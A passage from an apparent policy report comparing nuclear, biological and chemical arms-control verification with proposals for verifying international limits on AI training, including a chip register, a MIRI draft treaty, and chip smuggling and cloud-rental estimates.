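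Inspectors have also learned to get involved before a plant opens. At the first IAEA inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York in 1969, they mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied down the readings. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, recall that operators of new plants at the time had to send the IAEA design details only six months before opening, so inspectors had to fit their equipment into a finished building. Inspectors of advanced AI would face the same problem, because companies are already building the data centres that inspectors would need to monitor.

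### Iraq and the sites it had not declared

The IAEA's standard agreement, introduced in the early 1970s, was meant to confirm that declared material stayed in peaceful use, not to find secret sites. Negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants, that most states could not build the whole chain of facilities needed for a bomb, and that governments would never let inspectors go wherever they wanted.

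After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had come close to making a nuclear bomb. Part of the secret programme was in buildings next to those the IAEA had been inspecting. Regular inspections had largely checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct, and they missed what Iraq had left out. Iran, Syria and Libya, which bought equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, also built secret facilities under the same type of inspection agreement without the IAEA noticing.

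The IAEA first responded by starting to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. Inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which can detect tiny particles of nuclear material. Further measures needed new legal authority, which the IAEA's members set out in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, take samples anywhere else in the country.

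The IAEA still has no reliable way of its own to find secret sites, and relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. But a government's rivals give little weight to its accusations, and documents can be forged. Inspectors can visit the site and collect evidence that other countries are more likely to believe.

No state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the standard safeguards agreement. But the Additional Protocol has had few real tests. When Baker wrote, Iran was the only known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme while applying the protocol. Many states have never accepted it, and in 2021 the IAEA was still investigating possible undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 states that had.

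### North Korea and Iran: detection without lasting compliance

In their first inspections in North Korea, in 1992, inspectors found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites, but in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The deal broke down, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Governments had about 14 years between the discovery and the first test, so faster detection would have made little difference.

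Iran accepted much closer inspection in a 2015 deal with six world powers. The IAEA gained access to uranium mines and centrifuge workshops in addition to the sites it usually inspected, and Iran needed approval for its foreign nuclear purchases. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment. Inspectors using the Additional Protocol found uranium particles at three undeclared sites, and Iran struggled to explain the particles. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

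On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day war, in which the United States also bombed Iranian nuclear sites. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium when the war began, but cannot establish how much it has now or where it is. If enriched to 60 per cent, this stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

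A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear sites, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. According to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, the head of the IAEA said that the memorandum required access for inspectors, while Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal.

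Iran's bombed nuclear sites were still closed to inspectors in November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but inspectors had also lost track of a stockpile they used to verify. They had been unable to verify it for almost 18 months, though the detection goal for such material is one month.

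Iran's stated reasons for restricting IAEA access include security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran may have other motives, but Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in Iraq, where inspections that could confirm compliance could also help the country's enemies choose targets. In Iran, confirming where the uranium is would also reveal its location to potential attackers.

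### From satellites to inspectors on the ground

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited weapons that each could count from outside the other's territory. In 1972, their first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) capped launchers for long-range missiles and restricted missile defences. The only authorised way to check compliance was by national technical means, such as satellites. The Soviets had rejected inspections for fear of espionage.

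Analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs, but not the warheads inside a missile, so the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons capped launchers and did not limit warheads. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. An AI agreement that capped only what satellites can see, such as the number of large data centres, might likewise encourage states to put better chips inside them.

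The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each side declared where its missiles were and let the other's inspectors count and measure them. Teams of about 30 foreign monitors lived near a few missile factories and watched the perimeters all year. They could not go inside, but they checked anything leaving that was large enough to contain a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) credits new methods of verifying missiles with helping to make the treaty possible. It also helped that Mikhail Gorbachev's government was far more willing than its predecessors to admit inspectors.

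The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons. Its successor, New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year and limited deployed warheads directly. It also dropped the permanent monitoring of factories, which had reportedly been expensive and not very useful. During an inspection, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. AI inspections would need a similar way to hide model weights and code.

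Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating across these three treaties. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. This is a good record, but neither side is widely thought to have attempted the most serious violation, a large hidden arsenal, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have found one.

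New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty's one permitted extension ran out on 5 February 2026. Its expiry ended the last legal basis for the United States and Russia to inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces.

### Test bans and the limits of detection

The ability to detect violations has also determined what governments could agree to ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where distant sensors could pick them up. It left out underground tests because seismologists could not yet reliably tell small explosions from earthquakes, and the superpowers could not agree on how many inspections would settle the doubtful cases. The United States had been funding research into better detection since 1959 through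 Project Vela.

By 1974 the two countries were ready to ban underground tests too, but only those above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Monitors abroad could easily detect a large explosion, but they could not measure its power accurately enough to tell whether it exceeded the limit, because the strength of the seismic signal also depends on the rock. Waves travelled more efficiently from the main Soviet test site than from the American one in Nevada. Analysts who assumed Nevada's geology therefore overestimated the size of Soviet explosions, and some Soviet tests looked like violations.

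In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed showed the size of the explosion. Both sides could then compare this measurement with their seismic readings. In 1990, after agreeing on new verification rules, they ratified the 1974 treaty.

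Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, names both Project Vela and the 1988 experiment as models for AI. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest, but the order of events supports its case. Governments paid for the research before they had a treaty that needed it, and the rivals tested the method together before relying on it. American and Chinese engineers could do the same for AI by testing the same monitoring equipment in one data centre in each country before either government accepted a limit.

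The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect, but its monitoring network is already running, with about 300 stations that detect shock waves or sample the air. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. It can still miss very small explosions, especially in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Supporters of a total ban have to accept that some violations would go unnoticed and argue that these would be too small to matter. Supporters of a ban on AI training runs above a certain size would similarly have to argue either that inspectors can detect any run just above the limit or that the runs they might miss are too small to be dangerous.

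### How far chips resemble plutonium

High-end chips, like fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), are scarce and costly to make, and their production is more concentrated than that of nuclear material. Chips are also easier to account for because they are separate items that can be counted. None are lost as residue in pipes, as nuclear material can be, so the expected difference between the records and a physical count is zero.

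Baker counts dual use as a similarity between nuclear technology and AI, because nuclear plants and data centres can both serve peaceful or forbidden purposes. But separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium have few buyers, while companies throughout the economy use AI chips. Baker's rough calculations suggest that AI inspections would cost no more than nuclear ones if they covered only large-scale AI development in data centres. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022. Baker's estimate fails if developers can do the same work on ordinary consumer chips, which inspectors could not realistically track.

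AI inspectors would also lack some of the nuclear inspectors' best evidence. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that a laboratory can identify, but there is no comparable physical trace of a forbidden training run. AI inspectors would also need to establish what a computer calculated, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after a few years of intense work.

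The moving threshold is harder to deal with. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell by two thirds every year, then after three years a significant quantity would be about 300 grams instead of 8 kg, and the 80 kg error at Rokkasho would be equivalent to 270 bombs instead of ten. Baker suggests lowering compute limits as algorithms improve, but each reduction would cover more sites and owners, and might require new negotiations.

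Baker is still cautiously optimistic, arguing that most of the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. This depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can later expand. The strongest nuclear verification systems all began as weaker ones. The IAEA started with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities, and took on undeclared ones only after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered.

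Nuclear inspections were slow to improve. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and some states still refuse it. An AI agreement that took as long to fix would be several generations of models behind. Baker found that the IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, while those that needed ratification in each country took years longer. The first AI agreement could therefore start with modest inspections, but it should give inspectors the power to adopt new methods and visit undeclared sites.

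## Biological arms control: a ban without inspectors

Nuclear inspection began with a few research reactors and grew from there. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has never had inspectors, although nearly every country has joined it. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use.

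### Why the ban rests on purpose

Article I of the convention forbids germs and toxins of types or in quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, along with the means of delivering them as weapons. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but keeping a tonne of the same strain in powder form would break the treaty. The convention has no list of forbidden germs or machines, and a list written in 1972 would have missed much of what genetic engineering later made possible. The criterion covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from talks on the convention.

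The drawback is that inspectors have to judge intentions. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible, because the equipment and processes that make a medicine can also make a weapon. Measuring quantities helps less than it does with plutonium, because bacteria multiply. A state can keep one frozen vial, destroy the rest before a visit and grow a new stock within weeks.

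The convention also lacks inspectors for political reasons. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspection, and the United States accepted a treaty without it, partly because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, having concluded that they added little to its nuclear deterrent. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The convention's support unit has four full-time staff, one of them in a post funded only until 2027, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

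The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans weapons by purpose, but it has inspectors. It also lists particular chemicals, and members must declare plants that handle more than a set amount of them. Inspectors visit these plants routinely. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects, which only a three-quarters majority of the governing council can stop. The host may conceal equipment and papers unrelated to the treaty.

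By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. They had less success with weapons that states didn't declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its stocks, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well one would work against a state determined to cheat.

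### The Soviet programme

Within about two years of signing the biological convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medicines. Behind this cover, its institutes, like the army's laboratories, prepared anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases for use in war. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, next to a civilian plant, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months of wartime. Because the factory did not need to store anthrax in peacetime, an inspector looking for a stockpile there might have found nothing.

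In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, a large Soviet city, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the military site but could not prove it from abroad, and some prominent American scientists found the meat story plausible. The argument over the cause lasted 13 years, until the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of the site. Two local pathologists had also hidden tissue samples, which showed that victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram had escaped.

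Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, and that he changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. The United States had kept its promise for two decades, but without inspections it had no good way to convince the people running the Soviet programme.

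British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. According to Alibek, staff cleaned out laboratories beforehand and used up the visitors' time with speeches and long meals. The visitors left with strong suspicions but no proof that would have convinced a third party. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, first civilian and then military. The civilian visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams' visits to sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer made the industry more opposed to foreign inspection. The three governments then failed to agree on rules for military sites, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the visiting teams. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

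### How import records exposed Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, had more success, largely because of sales records. Iraq denied having made biological weapons and claimed that its Al Hakam factory made animal feed. UNSCOM asked supplier countries what they had sold to Iraq and learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria, most of it in 1988.

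Iraq said the media were for hospitals. But its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them almost two centuries, and growth media keep for only about five years. The media had arrived in large drums instead of the small packs that hospitals buy. Inspectors could not find about 17 tonnes. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that Iraq had probably used the missing media to make weapons material. In July Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August, Iraq also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

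UNSCOM had powers that Iraq accepted only because it had lost a war. Its method could show that material was missing, which is a good reason to ask questions, but not whether someone had hidden it, used it or thrown it away. Iraq never fully documented what had happened to the media and the germs grown in them, and before the 2003 invasion American officials cited the gap as evidence of hidden weapons. Investigators found none afterwards.

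### The protocol that failed in 2001

Meanwhile, the convention's members were trying to add inspections. In 1994 they set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument, including "possible verification measures" (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2023). The convention's reliance on purpose caused disagreement from the start. Some states argued that defining the terms in Article I would in effect amend the convention, while others thought verification impossible without definitions, according to a negotiating text of the BWC Ad Hoc Group.

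By 2001 the draft protocol was about 200 pages long. Members would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly selected declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that a country that cheated could leave a secret site off its declaration, or clean up a declared one before a visit. Honest countries, it said, would expose valuable production methods to commercial rivals, and biodefence research to enemies looking for weak points. The United States expected to bear much of this burden because of its large biotechnology industry. It also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls.

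An American experiment supports the first argument. Around 1999 a Pentagon agency had a team build a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts to see whether anyone would notice. The team spent less than $2 million, made harmless bacteria similar to anthrax, and apparently went undetected. But when newspapers revealed the project in September 2001, it also became clear that the United States had biodefence projects that foreign inspectors might have struggled to distinguish from a weapons programme.

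The protocol's supporters, who included America's European allies, replied that inspections did not have to catch every violation. A cheating state that declared its plant would have to keep up a convincing cover story in front of experts, and one that hid its plant would risk an investigation if anyone revealed it. Drug companies already let in safety inspectors, and chemical companies had learned to protect their secrets during inspections.

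The Soviet case suggests that the Americans were right about how little a visit can prove, but they compared the protocol with reliable detection when the alternative was no inspection at all. By the formula given earlier, even a 30 per cent chance of being caught deters a state that would lose more than 2.3 times what it hoped to gain. No one knows whether the protocol would have reached 30 per cent. The United States then proposed ending the group's mandate, and verification stayed off the agenda for two decades.

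### New talks and an American surprise

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group missed its target of finishing in 2025. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of a final report's text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group's last session was due to open on 7 December, with five working days to settle the rest.

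The percentage overstates the progress on verification. Members have provisionally accepted only another group to discuss it. Under the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, the new group would present its conclusions at the review conference after next, due in 2032. Members still disagree about what verification should cover. In February the United States wanted to limit the discussion to the ban on acquiring weapons and the duty to destroy them, CBW Events reported. Others wanted to include the convention's promise of cooperation on peaceful biology. A compromise in August settled most of the wording on the new group's topics, but the United States had also questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, which other states consider essential.

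Export controls are another obstacle. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale. Everything needs consensus, and the provisional agreements lapse unless members accept the whole report. The draft includes some practical improvements, such as a committee of up to 25 experts to follow developments in biology and a larger support unit.

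The American position had seemed to change on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". But according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a disarmament specialist's account, the US government published no plan and submitted no working paper to the talks that December.

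Instead, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the event's flyer, included the question "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but the closing call for effective verification did not mention AI. The Trench reported that the speakers avoided questions about how to establish that such a system worked.

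AI could still help inspectors by comparing trade records, publications and declarations much faster than UNSCOM's staff could work through import data. But members would first have to agree to supply the data, trust whoever ran the system, and let someone visit the sites it flagged, and they have been unable to agree on such things since 1972.

### Where AI resembles biology

Some AI research would be about as hard to inspect as biology. A team looking for better training algorithms needs an office and perhaps a modest number of chips, and the same people can work on a permitted product while also developing a more advanced model that is banned. Anthropic's voluntary wait bars a new model from research "aimed at improving" future ones, so it depends on the purpose of the work, much as Article I does. A government could also hide a military project inside a civilian AI company, as the Soviet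 Union hid its biological weapons work inside Biopreparat.

Large AI training runs are a better target for inspectors than germ factories. The Pentagon's team could buy the parts for a germ factory commercially for less than $2 million, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of scarce chips, which can't be regrown from a frozen sample as germs can. Chips also last for years, unlike growth media. But as better algorithms reduce the hardware needed, training runs will become harder to inspect, as germ factories are.

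An AI agreement could follow the chemical convention in combining a broad ban with a narrower list of what inspectors check. The ban might cover any attempt to build superintelligence, however small the project, while inspectors checked only chip stocks and training runs above a threshold. That threshold would need frequent revision. Members of the chemical convention can change their lists by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, 20 months after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. The biological convention's members, who need consensus, have spent more than three decades discussing how to add verification. If an AI treaty postponed inspection and required consensus to introduce it, any member could block it, including one that was cheating.

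## Counting AI chips and following them

An AI agreement could begin with a register of chips. Inspectors would have to record each new chip as it left the factory and find the millions that companies already own.

### From chipmaking machines to servers

Production begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Chip factories turn the wafers into logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory into a finished AI chip, and an assembler builds the chips into servers, often eight to a server.

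| Stage | What inspectors could count | Whom they would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| **Lithography** | Machines and the wafers they process | The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type |
| **Logic chips** | Wafers and the chips cut from them | Mainly TSMC; two or three plants make most AI processors |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | Memory stacks | Two or three companies with most of the market |
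| **Packaging and testing** | Finished chips, by serial number | TSMC and a few contractors |
| **Servers** | Servers and the chips inside | Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others |
| **Sale and use** | Chips installed at each site | Distributors, cloud companies and owners worldwide |

Most of these figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The figures describe 2025, and the main exception is China's growing chip industry. Because the supply chain has few participants at the start and many by the end, it makes sense to register chips at the packaging plant and follow them from there.

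Inspectors could also check one stage of production against another, much as nuclear inspectors account for a plant's plutonium. An H100 has five working memory stacks. If a packaging plant takes in 5.5 million stacks and reports one million H100s, it must explain what happened to the other half a million stacks. Some chips fail their tests, and a dishonest plant could report good chips as failures. The MIRI draft therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

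Under the draft, any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, whereas a country that built factories and then left the agreement could produce chips for much longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, is a diplomatic problem because China claims Taiwan. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

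### A draft treaty built on a chip register

The MIRI draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other powers could join later. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body that runs the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

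| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Below 10^22 FLOP** | No report or approval needed |
| **10^22 to 10^24 FLOP** | Advance report, approval by inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| **Above 10^24 FLOP** | Banned |
| **Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model older than the agreement** | Banned |

A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to attend in person and approve the run in writing, and they could not take any data away. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

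These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier would need twice that. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the frontier to leave room for better algorithms and because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

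The register would cover every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or work on the same job. On favourable assumptions, a cluster just too small to register could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, in about a week. It would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban starts.

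Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and list each one's location, chip types, serial numbers and connections. They would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely.

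To find existing chips, officials would compare owners' reports with several years of sales records, interview technicians, offer to buy chips, and pose as customers to catch illegal dealers. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100, though their own limit is 16. They acknowledge that moving the chips may require new data-centre space, which would be hard to build in 120 days.

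### Objections to the draft

The draft also restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered sites and faster AI chips. This is its most controversial part. The restrictions are included because the compute needed for a given capability is falling, by two thirds each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After three years at that rate, work that now takes 16 H100s would fit on less than one, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. But such research, like biological research, is hard to inspect. If the restrictions failed, the limits would have to keep falling, and either the United States or China could block each reduction.

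Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets and create powers that a government could abuse. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks, and that a race would concentrate power in far fewer hands. Readers who think the risk is much lower, or who expect advanced models to help make their successors safe, will probably think the plan gives up too much.

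The burden would also extend far beyond the frontier companies. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 H100-hours, which cost $7,000 to rent at $2.50 an hour. A university group with that budget would need American and Chinese officials present before it could start. A higher monitoring threshold would spare such groups, but inspectors would learn less about how fast algorithms were improving.

Others might find the draft too lenient because it leaves existing chips intact, so a country that abandons the agreement can start a large training run almost immediately. That country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories. Scher and colleagues decided that the benefits of today's AI were worth the shorter warning time.

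The draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building better ones. By late 2026 they could, which is why Amodei wants companies to wait before using a new model for that purpose. Scher and colleagues wrote that once such models existed, an agreement would have to control inference too, with more intrusive inspections.

### What 1 per cent of the world's chips could do

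Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and the register misses 1 per cent, or 200,000. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, about half the low-precision speed used earlier. If the missing chips average 40 per cent of that, together they perform

200,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 146 days. The same chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth as much, in three and a half hours.

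The real stock is larger. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI, puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. One per cent of that would finish the run in 133 days. If the stock has doubled since then, 1 per cent would take 66 days.

A register that is 99 per cent complete becomes less reassuring each year as the stock of chips grows, because the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share. A cheat could complete 10^24 FLOP in a year with only about 80 H100s, or four of every million chips in a stock of 20 million. No register is likely to be that accurate. Counting could rule out a very large secret project, but enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's would depend on other methods. The cheat would still have to make the missing chips work together, which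 is harder if they are scattered among hundreds of owners.

### What smuggling shows about leakage

Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

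Epoch AI reached this figure by simulating the trade from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it added up cases from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave a middle estimate of 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the chips each might sell in a year and added some for buyers who avoid dealers, which gave 700,000.

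The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses. Detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced the figure of one quarter, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either. Averaging the two simulations also gave a narrower range than either alone, so the published range may understate the uncertainty.

Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the known total. One involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 processors at the company's sites. As with Iraq's growth media, the gap of about 50,000 does not show where the missing processors went.

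The other case concerns the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder, an employee and a broker over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China. Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, reported that the broker signed a plea agreement in September. On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive, who allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed. They also allege that a Japanese front company bought more than 1,000 servers and sent them to China. According to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and prosecutors describe the employee and the executive as fugitives.

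Epoch AI had counted the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases separately. If the new allegations are true, some servers may have been counted twice, which would make the known total too high.

The most worrying allegation for a chip register is that the smugglers set up replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had gone to China (AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). An inspector who counts servers, or even reads their labels, can miss this. A better test would be to pick servers at random and run a calculation on them that only the real chips could finish in time.

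Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, his defence is that Nvidia did not know.

Fewer chips might be smuggled under a treaty, because it would oblige both governments to search for them, whereas export controls are one-sided and selling smuggled chips is legal inside China. But a government that planned to cheat could leave its smuggled chips off the register, and suppliers' records would not lead inspectors to them. Epoch AI's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or about 6 per cent of the world's stock, so American officials would have no reliable total to compare with China's declaration.

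### Rented chips

A company can also train a model on rented chips. Cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet, and American law allowed Chinese companies to rent chips that they could not buy, even in data centres inside the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It also reports that the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not include such rentals.

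Tan notes that INF Tech had far too few chips to train a new frontier model, but the MIRI draft would still count them as a large cluster. A B200 is worth a little over two H100s, so 2,300 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Tencent's 15,000 could do it in less than a day.

A register that records only where chips are and who owns them would count the compute Tencent rents in Japan as Japan's. If an agreement capped each country's chips, a state could stay under its cap and rent more abroad. The MIRI draft partly avoids this by monitoring chips wherever they are, whoever the customer is. Rentals in countries outside the agreement would still go unmonitored, unless suppliers refused to sell chips to those countries.

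Governments could require cloud companies to identify and report their large customers. But a customer can split a job among several providers, rent through shell companies or disguise its internet address. Tan adds that the US export control agency is already struggling to check hardware exports, so the cloud companies would have to do most of the work.

Americans disagree about whether to restrict chip rentals to Chinese customers at all. Supporters of restrictions say it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use through rental. Opponents expect China to retaliate, for instance by withholding rare earths, and fear that data centres in South-East Asia would switch to Chinese chips. They also argue that rentals may let American intelligence agencies observe Chinese AI work. This last point matters for verification, because a rival's training run may be easier to observe on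 someone else's chips than in its own secret data centre.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

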